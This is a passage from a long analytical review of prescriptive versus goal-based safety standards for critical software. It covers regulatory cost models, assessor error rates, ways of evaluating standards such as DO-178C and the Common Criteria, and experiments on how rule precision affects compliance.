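| 45 | £2,250,000 | £2,900,000 | £2,225,000 |
| 100 | £5,000,000 | £4,000,000 | £2,500,000 |

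The goal-based standard is cheapest for fewer than about 45 projects, and the rule with alternatives is cheapest for more than that. The rule alone is never cheapest, because requesting an alternative costs less than following a rule that suits the project badly. It would be cheapest if a request cost more than £200,000, which is one reason the expense of FAA issue papers and specialist reviews matters so much.

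If half of the projects needed an alternative, the regulator would need 80 projects to recover the cost of writing the rule. An industry that starts ten projects a year would have to use the original rule for about four and a half years to reach even the earlier break-even point of 45. If the rule also took five years to draft, as Robens found was typical, the thinking behind it would be more than nine years old by then. This is the best version of the argument for using prescription with settled technologies and goals with new ones.

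Kaplow adds that the wording of a requirement matters less than what people know about how the adjudicator will decide. If everyone expects a court to follow a certain government study, an open-ended law works much like a rule. DO-333, the aviation supplement on formal methods, had a similar effect for applicants who wanted to use proof.

The other qualification is that a rule can be detailed and sensitive to context. Kaplow observes that many safety regulations are far more so than anything a jury would produce if asked an open question. The regulator in the example could spend more on drafting and cover the awkward projects too. This would save an average of £5,000 a project, so if the extra drafting cost £500,000, it would pay for itself after 100 projects.

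### When assessors make mistakes

These sums assume that the assessor accepts every good alternative and rejects every bad one. Without that assumption, the answer depends on five quantities. Let *q* be the share of proposed alternatives that are sound, meaning at least as safe as the published method. Let *a* be the chance that the assessor accepts a sound proposal, and *b* the chance that the assessor accepts an unsound one. Let *g* be the gain from using a sound alternative and *l* the loss from using an unsound one. A developer whose proposal fails goes back to the published method, with no gain or loss. Allowing alternatives then pays when

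*q* · *a* · *g* > (1 − *q*) · *b* · *l*.

Suppose that 70 of 100 proposals are sound (*q* = 0.7). The assessor accepts 63 of the sound ones (*a* = 0.9), and each brings a gain of 1, so the total gain is 63. If the assessor also accepts one in five of the 30 unsound proposals (*b* = 0.2), and each of those six brings a loss of 5, the total loss is 30 and allowing alternatives is worthwhile. If the assessor accepts half of the unsound proposals (*b* = 0.5), the loss rises to 75, and the regulator would do better to insist on the published method. With these figures, allowing alternatives does more harm than good once *b* exceeds 0.42.

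A loss only five times the gain is low for safety engineering, where an alternative may save some months of testing but lead to the loss of an airliner. If *l* were 1,000, with the other figures unchanged, *b* would have to be below 0.0021, so the assessor could accept no more than about one in 480 unsound proposals. No one should expect that of a human reviewer. The case for flexibility would then depend on the quality of the proposals. If 99 in 100 were sound, the assessor could accept nearly 9 per cent of the unsound ones and the gains would still outweigh the losses.

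Strictness does not solve the problem by itself. A cautious assessor might accept only 2 per cent of unsound proposals but also only 30 per cent of sound ones. In the original example, with a loss of 5, the net gain per 100 proposals would be 18, compared with 33 for the more lenient assessor. However, developers with weak methods are more likely to apply to a lenient assessor, which lowers *q*. At *b* = 0.2, alternatives produce a net loss once fewer than about 53 per cent of proposals are sound.

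The inequality also uses the published method as the safe baseline. Penny and colleagues would dispute that for innovative industries, where they think an outdated rule can create unnecessary danger. There, the gain from a sound alternative is larger, and the loss from an unsound one may be smaller. An error in a published rule also affects every developer who follows it, whereas an assessor's error about one alternative affects only one project unless others copy it.

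Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, modelled a similar dilemma in accounting, where a regulator chooses between one benchmark for all projects and principles that imply a different benchmark for each. In the model, principles gave investors more relevant information because the benchmark fitted the project, but they were harder to enforce.

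### Costs that only the developer knows

Kaplow's model also treats the cost of compliance as public knowledge. In practice, a firm knows what a precaution would cost it, and the regulator has to guess. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) examined the consequences in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*. They used bank capital as their main example but meant the model to apply to safety regulation too.

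In their numerical example, a precaution is worth 0.5 to the public. It costs a low-cost firm 0.1 and a high-cost firm 1, so ideally only low-cost firms would take it. The regulator doesn't know which firms are low-cost or what share of them are, and must set the same requirement for all. If it sets a rule at the start, it has to use the average cost. If it expects half the firms to be low-cost, that average is 0.55, which is more than the benefit, so the best rule is to require nothing, with a net benefit of zero.

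The regulator could instead tell firms to take due care, watch what they do, and then decide what to require. With many small firms, those with low costs take the precaution and those with high costs do not, since each treats its own costs as a clue to everyone else's and so to what the regulator will decide. The regulator then requires the precaution from everyone if more than 55 per cent of firms have taken it, and otherwise requires it from no one. Firms that guessed wrong pay 0.05 to change. Even after those payments, the average gain is 0.076 per firm, compared with zero under the rule. The gain falls to 0.046 if a roughly even mix of low-cost and high-cost firms is more likely from the start, because waiting is worth less when the regulator already knows more.

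With the same figures, a regulator who could see each firm's costs and ask only the low-cost firms to take the precaution would gain 0.2. Regulators who approve alternatives one at a time are trying to get closer to this by fitting the requirement to each firm, but this gives every firm a reason to say that its costs are high.

A single large firm can gain more by leaving out a precaution than by exaggerating. Suppose a precaution is worth £500,000 to the public and would cost a manufacturer £100,000 to include from the start, or £450,000 more to add to a finished product. If the manufacturer leaves it out, a regulator who later weighs costs against benefits will let the product through, because the precaution would then cost £550,000. A rule announced at the start would have secured a net benefit of £400,000. Kotowski and colleagues found that in cases like this the regulator does better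 to set the rule before the firm designs the product. With many small firms, too, the best rule does at least as well as waiting if changing a design later costs more than the precaution costs a low-cost firm.

Changes late in a safety-critical project are usually expensive, so this result is a serious warning about flexible regimes that judge only the finished product. Early agreement removes much of the danger. The FAA wants to agree on an alternative before the applicant uses it. Barrell explained that offshore operators had to submit safety cases well in advance so that they could discuss them with the regulator "before irrevocable decisions are taken". In both arrangements, the developer proposes the method, and the assessor can reject it before changes become expensive.

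Rules are immune to this kind of manoeuvring in Kotowski and colleagues' model because the regulator writes them alone. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2004), in *General and Specific Legal Rules*, point out that whoever writes a rule for a specific activity typically depends on the regulated firms for information, and these firms may try to shape the rule in their own interest. Woolfson claimed that the offshore industry had effectively vetoed successive sets of regulations in negotiation. Under prescription, firms may therefore manoeuvre when the rules are drafted instead of when projects are approved.

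Kotowski and colleagues also assume that the regulator knows how much good the precaution does and enforces its decision without error. But a developer who proposes an alternative engineering method may know more than the assessor about its cost and its chance of failing. Kaplow thinks it efficient to let people report on themselves when they can get the information much more cheaply than the government can, and a safety case is partly a report of this kind. He warns, though, that some people who self-report gather information only to decide how best to describe their conduct. A developer could likewise spend months improving the argument in a safety case without changing the system.

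### Two worldviews

Changing the numbers in these models can reverse their recommendations, and people in the dispute seldom have the numbers. In *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, Rae and McDermid (2012) attributed the preference for one kind of regulation over the other to "worldviews", meaning the assumptions and expectations people bring to the question. Whether goal-based regulation brings benefits or pitfalls depends on whether its worldview holds. Rae and McDermid asked whether the choice between worldviews is entirely subjective or whether evidence could favour one. They reached no definite conclusion, but thought they could indicate how to look for such evidence.

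The models suggest that a person's choice between goals and rules will depend mainly on what they expect of developers, assessors and technology. Those who expect competent, candid developers, skilled assessors and fast-changing technology will prefer goals, while those who expect corner-cutting, overworked assessors and familiar technology will prefer rules. Most of these expectations could in principle be checked against data. Records of applications would show how many projects needed an alternative and what it cost them to get one. Comparing the methods firms chose under a goal with those they had used under a rule would show whether freedom led them to better methods or merely cheaper ones.

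The assessor's error rate is harder to measure. A researcher could plant known faults in a set of proposals and count how many of those proposals the assessors accepted, to estimate *b* for faults of that kind. The share of real proposals that are unsound is harder still to measure, because someone would have to identify the unsound ones. If an unsound method raises the rate of catastrophe from one per billion hours to one per ten million hours, a whole fleet may be retired before anyone notices.

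## How flexibility affects the evaluation of a standard

If a fleet can retire before anyone notices that a method was unsound, it is also hard to tell whether the standard that allowed the method works. On 13 May 2014, researchers, engineers and regulators met in Newcastle upon Tyne to discuss how to find out. Graydon and Holloway, who organised the workshop, described current practice as an experiment. Regulators accept software because it conforms to a standard, and people learn only later whether the systems that use it are safe. Unless someone collects well-chosen data along the way, the experiment is unplanned and unlikely to show whether the standard works.

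Graydon and Holloway use the word *recipe* for a particular combination of methods that conforms to a standard. In the recipe they thought most common, developers write requirements at several levels of detail, review each level against the one above, and test the software first in pieces and then as a whole. Another recipe might rely on code written in SPARK, a programming language designed to make proof practical. Both could conform to the same standard but might not produce equally safe software. Graydon and Holloway therefore thought that studying how well each recipe works could matter as much as studying whether the standard works.

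### Four meanings of "work"

Few standards define success in a way that anyone could test. ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, promises guidance to "help avoid" certain risks, but does not say how much risk should remain. The workshop produced four candidate definitions. A standard might be said to work if it does one of the following:

- It limits the uncertainty about how the software will behave or affect safety.
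- It makes developers less likely to make certain known mistakes, or more likely to catch them.
- It makes developers more competent, by teaching good practice or by keeping incompetent firms out.
- It gives certifiers the power to insist on a safer design or to block an unsafe one.

Graydon and Holloway considered the first definition the most relevant to deciding whether to put a system into service, but they thought too little was known to say whether any standard met it. The second is easier to test but less informative about new technology. For example, a ban on most backward jumps in a program might have prevented errors when engineers wrote in assembly language, but it makes no sense in most modern languages. On the third, several participants believed that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without their standards.

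The effect of flexibility depends on how one defines a good standard. If a standard requires developers to "show that the software always responds in time" without specifying a method, a skilled certifier could use the requirement to demand better evidence from almost any developer, but a novice would learn little from it. The novice would learn more from a detailed list of timing analyses, though the certifier would then have less room to ask for anything not on the list.

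It also complicates evaluation that DO-178C is mainly about correctness, meaning whether the software does what its requirements say. As Holloway and Graydon explain, it relies on a separate safety process to get those requirements right. An accident count used to judge DO-178C would therefore include accidents in which the software correctly carried out a dangerous requirement.

### Text, practice and recipe

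Researchers also have to choose what to examine. Graydon and Holloway discuss three possibilities.

| What researchers examine | What they can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the standard | Whether the wording is ambiguous, and whether any requirement addresses a given kind of error | What developers and assessors actually do |
| The standard as applied | The combined effect of the wording, its interpretation and the outside checks | Which of these caused the result |
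| A recipe | How well one combination of methods works, under any standard that permits it | Most effects of the standard and of outside assessment |

A standard's text is the easiest part to study, because anyone can buy a copy and one researcher can analyse it alone. But the more variety a standard permits, the less a researcher can learn about practice from its text. Graydon and Holloway cite the British defence safety standard, which applies to everything from a soldier's personal equipment to an aircraft carrier. Practice may also fall short of the published guidance. Nicholson, Osborne and Hawkins (2021), in *An "As Desired" Model of the Software Safety Assurance Lifecycle*, reported anecdotal evidence that accepted good practice was not reaching working engineers, and began an empirical study of the reasons.

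Project records show what happened in practice, but private firms hold most of them and may fear that disclosure would help competitors or lead to lawsuits. The records also may not be comparable, because one firm might log every defect and another only those it finds after unit testing.

Even with good records, it may be hard to tell what went wrong. Wiels (2014), in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards*, compared certification to a formal verification technique in which engineers check a simplified model of a program that is too complicated to check directly. The method is sound if whatever they prove about the model is also true of the program. DO-178C similarly replaces the question "is this software correct?" with a list of objectives that assessors can check. Engineers have found bugs in certified software, so meeting the objectives does not guarantee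 correctness. Wiels pointed out that it is difficult to tell whether the objectives left something out or the developers did not do enough to meet them. In the first case the committee should change the standard, and in the second the assessor should have rejected the work.

Studying recipes helps with this problem, because a recipe specifies what the developers did. The results also apply to other standards that allow the same recipe, including goal-based ones. However, they don't account for the effect of outside audits. If developers work more carefully when they expect an outside audit, a study of the recipe only in externally certified projects would overestimate how well it works in a company that checks its own work. A regulator who relaxed outside assessment because of those results could remove part of what made the recipe succeed.

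Researchers can also test individual techniques that a standard might prescribe. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply three methods of hazard analysis to a train door control, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The students identified a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, the newest method, than with the two traditional ones, but STPA took more time for people with little experience of it. An experiment like this can show cause and effect, though professionals might perform differently from students.

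The evidence for many other ingredients is thin. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018), a survey of the field, found that strong evidence of how well formal methods work in practice was still scarce. A method's value may also depend on what is used with it. When Airbus's engineers replaced some software tests with proof, they noticed that they had fewer chances to find hardware faults. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) feared a larger loss of this kind, because developers trying to cut costs could stop doing something that matters if nobody knows why a standard works so well.

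### How a changing mix distorts the record

The choice of recipe can greatly affect the evidence. Suppose a standard permits two recipes, and on average software built with recipe A fails dangerously once in 10 million operating hours, while software built with recipe B does so once in 1 million.

If recipe A accounts for 90 per cent of the hours, the average failure rate under the standard is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 failures per 10 million hours.

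If A's share falls to 50 per cent, perhaps because B is cheaper, the average becomes

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 failures per 10 million hours.

The failure rate has almost tripled, although the text is the same and neither recipe has become worse. A researcher unaware of the two recipes might conclude that assessors had become lenient or that the standard no longer suited modern systems.

The distortion can also hide an improvement. Suppose the committee publishes a new edition that halves each recipe's failure rate, while A's share falls from 90 to 50 per cent. The new average is 2.75 failures per 10 million hours, about 45 per cent higher than before. Anyone comparing the editions by their overall records would prefer the old one, although the new one is safer.

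Small samples add noise even when the mix stays the same. Suppose projects are equally likely to use A or B, and a researcher picks ten at random, all with the same number of operating hours. About one sample in six will include at least seven A projects and average at most 3.7 failures per 10 million hours. Another one in six will include at most three A projects and average at least 7.3. A researcher comparing two equally good standards could therefore find one about twice as dangerous as the other, even if they knew every project's true failure rate.

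These errors disappear if the researcher knows which recipe each project used and analyzes the projects for each recipe separately. But safety engineering seldom has enough data to split up this way.

### How many hours each recipe needs

The formula used earlier for product service history, e^(−λ*T*), also applies to recipes. With λ at one failure per million hours, the formula equals 0.05 when *T* is about 3 million hours. So 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is lower than λ requires about 3 million hours without a failure, or about 4.7 million hours if one failure occurs.

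Five recipes would need 3 million failure-free hours each, or 15 million in total if the industry uses them equally. If the rarest recipe accounts for 5 per cent of use, the industry needs 60 million hours before that recipe reaches 3 million.

Pooling the recipes reduces the total operating experience needed, but the resulting bound applies only to their average failure rate. Suppose that software built to a standard has run for a total of 3 million hours without a failure, and recipe B accounts for a tenth of that. The 300,000 hours of experience with B show only that its failure rate is probably below one in 100,000 hours. The same problem can arise within a recipe, since one team can follow it with more skill than another.

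Testing can sometimes replace experience in service. According to Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), 4.61 million successful tests are needed for 99 per cent confidence that a program fails on fewer than one input in a million. An automated system at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, where Ashmore worked, tested a control algorithm already in service. It ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a 32-core computer could complete 4.61 million in under eight minutes.

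Test inputs must resemble those the software will receive in use, the test computer must behave like the real one, and testers need an automatic way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Software that runs continuously and depends on timing is much harder to test, because it needs 4.61 million hours of testing, or about 526 years on one machine. Each set of tests measures only one program, so researchers comparing recipes would need to test several programs built with each.

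### Reconstructing a standard's argument

The shortage of data led several people to look for ways to judge a standard by reasoning. *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* (Graydon and Kelly, 2013) treats a standard as an unstated argument. The standard requires certain evidence, and people who rely on the standard believe that this evidence supports a conclusion, such as "this product is secure enough". An analyst can write out the argument and look for gaps.

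The method has three steps. The analyst first records the conclusion, the required evidence and the claims that connect them, using the standard's own words wherever possible to preserve any confusing passages. The analyst then criticises the argument, looking for hidden assumptions, vague terms, fallacies and useful evidence that the standard does not require. Finally, the analyst checks each criticism against the original text and discards those caused by a mistake in the first step.

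Graydon and Kelly tried this on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology products. Like software safety standards, it relies on indirect evidence about the product and how its developers made it. Graydon raised 173 issues over several weeks and discarded 52 after checking them. Of the 121 that remained, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned misleading or inadequate explanations, and most of the other 33 concerned vague wording.

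The Common Criteria required some developers to supply source code from which the product could be built, but did not require complete evidence that they had built the product from that code. If they had used a different version, reviewing the code would reveal nothing about the product. The standard's flexibility also allowed developers to choose which assurance requirements to meet without giving a convincing reason. They had to explain the choice, but under the accompanying manual for evaluators, any explanation without obvious inconsistencies was acceptable.

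Several rounds of ordinary review had missed these problems or left them in place. But the method examines only the text, and experienced evaluators might make up for some of the text's gaps. Graydon and Kelly had no objective way to rank the problems, and they did not analyze the manual, even though it clarifies some of the vague terms.

When Holloway and Graydon later reconstructed the argument in DO-178C, they often could not find out why an objective was included. In those cases they recorded a trivial reason rather than guess. They thought guessing would lead to endless disagreement, because the committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but did not agree on the specific reasons. It agreed even less about why particular objectives applied at particular assurance levels.

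This is a serious difficulty for alternative means of compliance, because the FAA wants applicants to explain how an alternative serves the purpose of the requirement it replaces. If the committee could not agree on the purpose, two assessors may not agree either. Holloway and Graydon suspected that the missing reasons contribute to the differences that applicants report between assessors. They also could not judge many parts of the argument in the abstract. For instance, whether a set of reviews gives enough confidence in the requirements depends on what a particular project's requirements and review records contain.

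### Comparing recipes by the doubts they leave

McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, proposed judging standards by how much uncertainty they remove. Some of that uncertainty is about the requirements, which may be wrong because engineers do not fully understand the system or its surroundings. The rest is about whether the software meets those requirements.

McDermid set out arguments in a form borrowed from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Each argument has a claim, the data behind it, a reason why the data support the claim, and any doubts that remain. In one example, developers claim that thorough testing has shown that the software meets its safety requirements. One doubt is that the program might still have a run-time error, such as a division by zero. The developers can address this with a code review or an analysis tool, but then they have to ask whether the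 reviewers are competent or the tool is reliable. An analyst can follow each doubt this way and see which doubts remain.

This approach suits flexible standards because it can compare different ways of meeting the same objective. For instance, unit proof removes doubt about untested inputs but introduces doubt about the compiler, which an analysis of the compiled code then addresses.

McDermid also suggested testing standards themselves by checking whether a higher assurance level leaves less uncertainty than a lower one, as it should if the levels mean anything. Experts could check this on paper first, and researchers could then run experiments with students or examine company data. McDermid speculated that some standards would fail the test because of how their requirements are worded, and gave the European railway software standard EN 50128 as an example. One weakness of the approach is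 that it identifies doubts without measuring them, so an analyst who finds two small doubts in one recipe and one large doubt in another still has to decide which is worse.

### From confidence in the absence of faults to reliability

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, tried to quantify this confidence. They asked what the final checks on critical software contribute, since developers do not expect them to find any faults and would be alarmed if they did. Their answer was that passing the checks increases confidence that the software contains no faults serious enough to matter.

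Let *p* be the probability that the software is free of such faults, and let *f* be the chance that a faulty program fails on any one flight. Fault-free software never fails, so the probability of completing *n* flights without a software failure is

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose *p* is 0.99 and *f* is one in 100,000. The probability of 10,000 flights without a failure is then about 0.999. Over 100 million flights, a faulty program would almost certainly fail, so the second term shrinks to nearly zero. The total still never falls below 0.99. Ordinary reliability testing cannot justify a prediction over so many flights, because it would need a comparable number of flights as evidence.

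Certifiers also want some protection in case the software does have a fault, and this has to come from experience. Since nobody knows *f*, Rushby and colleagues used the value that gives the most pessimistic prediction of the software's chance of completing its remaining flights without failing. They found that if *p* is above 0.9, this predicted chance stays well above *p* once the software has completed more than a tenth of the total flights without failing. By their formula, with *p* at 0.9 and exactly a tenth completed, the chance is at least about 0.93.

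Flight tests alone can't provide that much experience. A test programme may include 1,000 flights, while a successful type of airliner may make 100 million. Rushby and colleagues suggested that certifiers in effect approve the aircraft in stages. The first 1,000 flights support a prediction up to about 10,000, which covers the early months of a small fleet. If nothing fails, those 10,000 flights support a prediction up to 100,000, and so on until the fifth prediction reaches 100 million.

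In the example with *p* at 0.9, however, experience adds only about 0.03 to the prediction, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the initial confidence. Rushby and colleagues proposed two ways to estimate that confidence. One was to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems meeting a particular group of objectives might ever fail because of a fault those objectives address. The other was to count how many such systems had been in use without ever failing in that way. They acknowledged that both had weaknesses.

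Flexibility affects both estimates. Suppose that 99 of 100 systems built with one recipe are fault-free, but only 90 of 100 built with another. If nine projects in ten use the better recipe, a certifier should estimate that 98.1 in 100 systems built to the standard are fault-free. If half of them use it, the estimate should be 94.5. Neither figure is right for any actual project, so the certifier needs a separate estimate for each recipe, and a new alternative has no past systems on which to base one.

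Rushby and colleagues offered this as a theory to test. They planned to check whether realistic numbers produced sensible predictions and whether certifiers recognised the theory as a description of their work. The theory gives regulators a reason to watch systems built with unfamiliar methods especially closely in early service, when they have the least experience to support their confidence.

### Would strict prescription make evaluation easier?

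A committee could try to avoid these problems by requiring everyone to use the same recipe. All the operating hours would then count towards one bound, and a change in the failure rate could not come from a change in the mix of recipes.

Much of the difficulty would remain, however. Fenton and Neil came across more than 250 software engineering standards and found no evidence that any was effective by their criteria. They were more concerned that standards were generally written in a way that made their effectiveness impossible to determine. Many had requirements too imprecise to check objectively, and some required methods that nobody had shown to be useful. If a standard requires "adequate" reviews, two firms can both comply and still do very different work.

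Fusani and Lami (2014), in *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, drew on years of assessing companies in several countries and reported that each assessor also interprets conformance in their own way. In one example, different readings of the lowest integrity level led developers to treat safety-related software as if only its quality mattered. Confidentiality agreements prevented Fusani and Lami from giving details, so readers cannot check how serious these cases were. Stricter rules might reduce the differences that came from the freedom to choose techniques, but other differences came from ambiguous or incomplete text in the standards.

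The American version of the Common Criteria scheme made its rules stricter by replacing graded assurance levels with "exact conformance", in which every product in a category must meet the same requirements and undergo the same prescribed tests. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study of how these evaluations go wrong, found that the depth of testing still varies. Evaluators can easily test how a device responds to a connection, because they control the other end. Testing how the same device starts a connection is harder, and they sometimes have to improvise their own tools, but the certificate records a pass in both cases.

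Patel also describes the search for unknown weaknesses, a part of the evaluation that nobody can prescribe step by step. Its depth depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. Patel draws partly on published documents and partly on work at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and does not estimate how often each problem occurs. Still, Patel's account shows that evaluators may check the same requirements differently.

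Low accident rates are hard to establish even under strict prescription. If every developer follows the same method, it still takes 3 million failure-free hours to establish a rate below one in a million per hour, and 3 billion to establish a rate below one in a billion.

Requiring every developer to use the same methods would remove a source of evidence, because nobody could compare those methods with others or find out whether the most expensive step achieves anything. Allowing different methods makes such comparisons possible, provided that someone records which developers used which methods. The comparisons would need care, because developers choose their own methods. If the best teams prefer proof, their software may be safer for reasons unrelated to proof.

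### What public certificates have revealed

The Common Criteria scheme publishes the kind of records needed for such comparisons. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates and used software to match the certified products to the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. They then checked whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid.

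They measured the relationship with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when there is no consistent trend. The correlation between a product's level and its number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.16). The correlation with their average severity was −0.28, a modest but statistically clear tendency for products at higher levels to have less severe vulnerabilities. By the workshop's definitions, this is some evidence that the higher levels help developers avoid or catch the worst mistakes, but not that they reduce the total number.

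Because applicants can choose a different level for each requirement, Janovsky and colleagues could also examine some requirements separately. Products with more demanding vulnerability assessment had less severe vulnerabilities (−0.34), as did those with more demanding test coverage (−0.33). They found no such benefit for the requirement on how a vendor fixes reported flaws.

These correlations do not establish a cause. Products at different levels may be of different kinds, and researchers may search popular products more thoroughly. Janovsky and colleagues found known vulnerabilities in only 362 certified products. Their matching was correct in 89 per cent of the cases they checked by hand, and they left out smartcards because that industry seldom reports to the database.

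Nothing comparable has been published for aviation. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) compared the Common Criteria with DO-178C, but it used interviews and published literature to identify options for designing a standard and did not measure how safe the certified software was. Daniels doubted that industry would release historical data on DO-178B, or even had it, and proposed an experiment instead. One team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D, and another would verify it to Level C and then continue to B and A. Researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent. With a small change, the experiment could compare two ways of meeting the same level.

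Some of the records needed to compare recipes in real projects may already exist in the plans and accomplishment summaries that applicants submit under DO-178C. Graydon and Holloway suggested that firms could give sensitive data to a trusted intermediary, which would combine and anonymise it for researchers. If that intermediary also received each system's failure reports, researchers could group systems by recipe and check whether an approved alternative had performed as well as the method it replaced.

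## Experiments and inspection studies: how people respond to precise and open requirements

Researchers in law, psychology and accounting have given people precise or open requirements and watched what they did. Hardly any of these studies involve engineers. Most test people who must comply with a requirement, and the best evidence about people who judge compliance comes from nursing homes.

### Loose wording and small temptations

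Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, gave people an editing task with either specific or vague instructions. They also varied whether they monitored participants and whether they appealed to their good faith, testing all eight combinations. Specific instructions led people to do more than the instructions required. This counts against the Robens committee's fear that detailed rules make people passive, since passive participants would have done only what was specified. But the specific instructions may also have taught participants what good editing looks like, and an experienced engineer would have less to learn from a detailed standard.

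Specific wording also seems to make excuses harder. Mulder, Jordan and Rink (2015), in *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions*, found across five studies that specific rules led to ethical decisions more often than general ones, because people rationalised less when the rule was specific. They ruled out the explanations that specific rules made people more afraid of punishment and that people saw no connection between the general rule and their decision.

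Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, measured the same temptation with money. Their 1,620 American participants moved a circle past a traffic light to a finish line on a screen. Each started with £1.00 and lost 5 pence a second until the circle reached the line. The rule was to wait for green, which came after 12 seconds, and participants knew nobody would punish them for going early. For half of them, the light turned yellow after nine seconds, so moving on yellow rather than green saved 15 pence.

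Among people who worked alone, 58 per cent waited for green when there was no yellow light, compared with 39 per cent when there was. The whole difference came from people who moved during the three yellow seconds, while the share who went on red stayed the same. The ambiguity therefore changed the behaviour only of people who would otherwise have obeyed the rule.

Some participants also saw what an earlier player had done. With no yellow light, compliance fell from 58 to 47 per cent when the earlier player had gone straight through the red, and to 39 per cent when the earlier player had waited nine seconds and then gone on red. It rose only slightly, to 64 per cent, when the earlier player had waited for green. Combining the yellow light with an earlier player who moved on yellow reduced compliance no more than either did alone, which suggests that many people need only one excuse and that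 a second has no further effect.

In *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, Feldman and Harel (2008) found that legal rules and open-ended standards had similar effects on compliance when participants knew nothing about how other people behaved. The effects differed when social norms were introduced, and a norm of noncompliance had a much greater effect than a norm of compliance. A second study found a similar relationship between ambiguity and self-interest. The effect of open wording may therefore depend a good deal on what people stand to gain and what they believe others are doing.

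The traffic-light rule is very different from a safety standard. It served no purpose and breaking it hurt nobody, whereas developers can at least see what a safety goal is for. American traffic lights also don't show yellow between red and green, so some participants may have been unsure what it meant, although an animation had shown them the sequence and the rule mentioned only green. The 58 per cent baseline is typical, however. In *Why people follow rules*, a series of online experiments with 14,034 people, between 55 and 70 per cent obeyed an arbitrary and costly rule when anonymous and alone.

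### Finance officers and the 75 per cent line

Experiments with accountants have often found the opposite. Most involve a decision about how to classify a lease. If a company has an operating lease on a machine, it can treat the payments much like rent. If it has a capital lease, it must record the machine as an asset and the future payments as a debt, which usually makes its finances look worse. Under the American standard in force at the time, a lease was a capital lease if it lasted at least 75 per cent of the machine's useful life. The international standard used the phrase "the major part" of that life.

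Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments with chief financial officers. Under the less precise standard, the officers were less likely to choose the accounting treatment that made the company look better. They also agreed with one another more, although the usual argument for precise standards is that they make companies' accounts comparable. A strong audit committee (the part of a company's board that oversees its accounts) made officers more cautious under the more precise standard but had no effect under the less precise one.

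The proposed explanation is that a numerical limit is easy to defend. A company whose lease runs for 74 per cent of a machine's life can show an auditor that it is below the limit. If the standard instead says "the major part", the company has to defend its judgement that 74 per cent does not qualify, and a regulator may disagree. Hunter, Rose and colleagues report in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* that Agoglia's team found evidence that worry about being second-guessed by regulators and concern for the economic substance of the deal accounted for the difference.

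Companies do seem to plan around such lines. Hunter and colleagues cite Imhoff and Thomas (1988), who studied an American standard that moved capital leases from the footnotes to the balance sheet. Companies that had relied on capital leases then cut them sharply and took on more operating leases.

They also describe an experiment by Peytcheva (2018) that involved no accounting. Participants had to classify a picture as a duck or a rabbit, and earned more for choosing the rabbit. When the picture was fairly clear, it made no difference whether they had precise or general guidelines. When it was ambiguous, fewer people chose the rabbit under general guidelines than under precise ones.

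Hunter and colleagues then showed that the lease result could reverse. Their 135 participants, from the United States and Bangladesh, had an average of 18 years' experience, and over half were chief financial officers. Each played a controller at a company just short of its forecast earnings, which it would reach if the lease counted as an operating lease. The lease ran for seven years with an option on an eighth, and participants had to judge whether to include the eighth year in the lease term. If the asset's life were ten years, including it would raise the term from 70 to 80 per cent of that life, above the American threshold.

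The researchers told half the participants that the company's managers could sell their shares at any time, and the other half that they could not sell for at least five years. Participants rated their decision from 1 (definitely an operating lease) to 10 (definitely a capital lease). Under the imprecise standard, the average was 6.9 when managers could sell immediately and 5.1 when they had to wait. Under the precise standard, the average was 0.8 points higher when they had to wait, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When managers had long-term incentives, participants therefore chose more cautious accounting under the precise standard than under the imprecise one.

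Hunter and colleagues think that managers who must hold their shares for years want to keep long-term debts off the balance sheet, and that their staff use vague wording in a standard to help them. They found that concern for economic substance partly explained the change under the imprecise standard, but found no sign in any condition that fear of regulators explained it. This weakens half of the account given for the earlier experiments.

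Participants who worked with the vague standard thought that "the major part" began at about 63 per cent on average, while those who worked with the 75 per cent rule put it at about 68. Some of the apparent caution under imprecise standards could therefore come from a lower threshold. Adjusting for this difference did not change the result, but when Hunter and colleagues kept only the participants who had applied the vague standard and put the threshold between 70 and 80 per cent, the key effect was no longer statistically clear.

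### What carries over to engineering

The tendency to aim for a numerical limit probably does carry over. If a standard requires tests to execute every line of a program, a developer can meet the target with tests that barely check the results. If it requires enough testing to justify confidence in the program, the developer has no number to aim for and must expect an argument about what is enough.

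That helps only if the argument takes place. Loose wording made the finance officers in the earlier experiments behave better, and they had to think about auditors and regulators, whereas loose boundaries made the online participants, who had nobody to answer to, behave worse. The results may differ because open requirements restrain people who expect to defend their choices to someone competent and tempt people who do not. Hunter and colleagues' finding about regulators counts against a simple version of this explanation, and none of these experiments settles the question. If the explanation is right, an applicant who has to agree an alternative method with the FAA in advance is closer to the finance officers than to the person at the traffic light.

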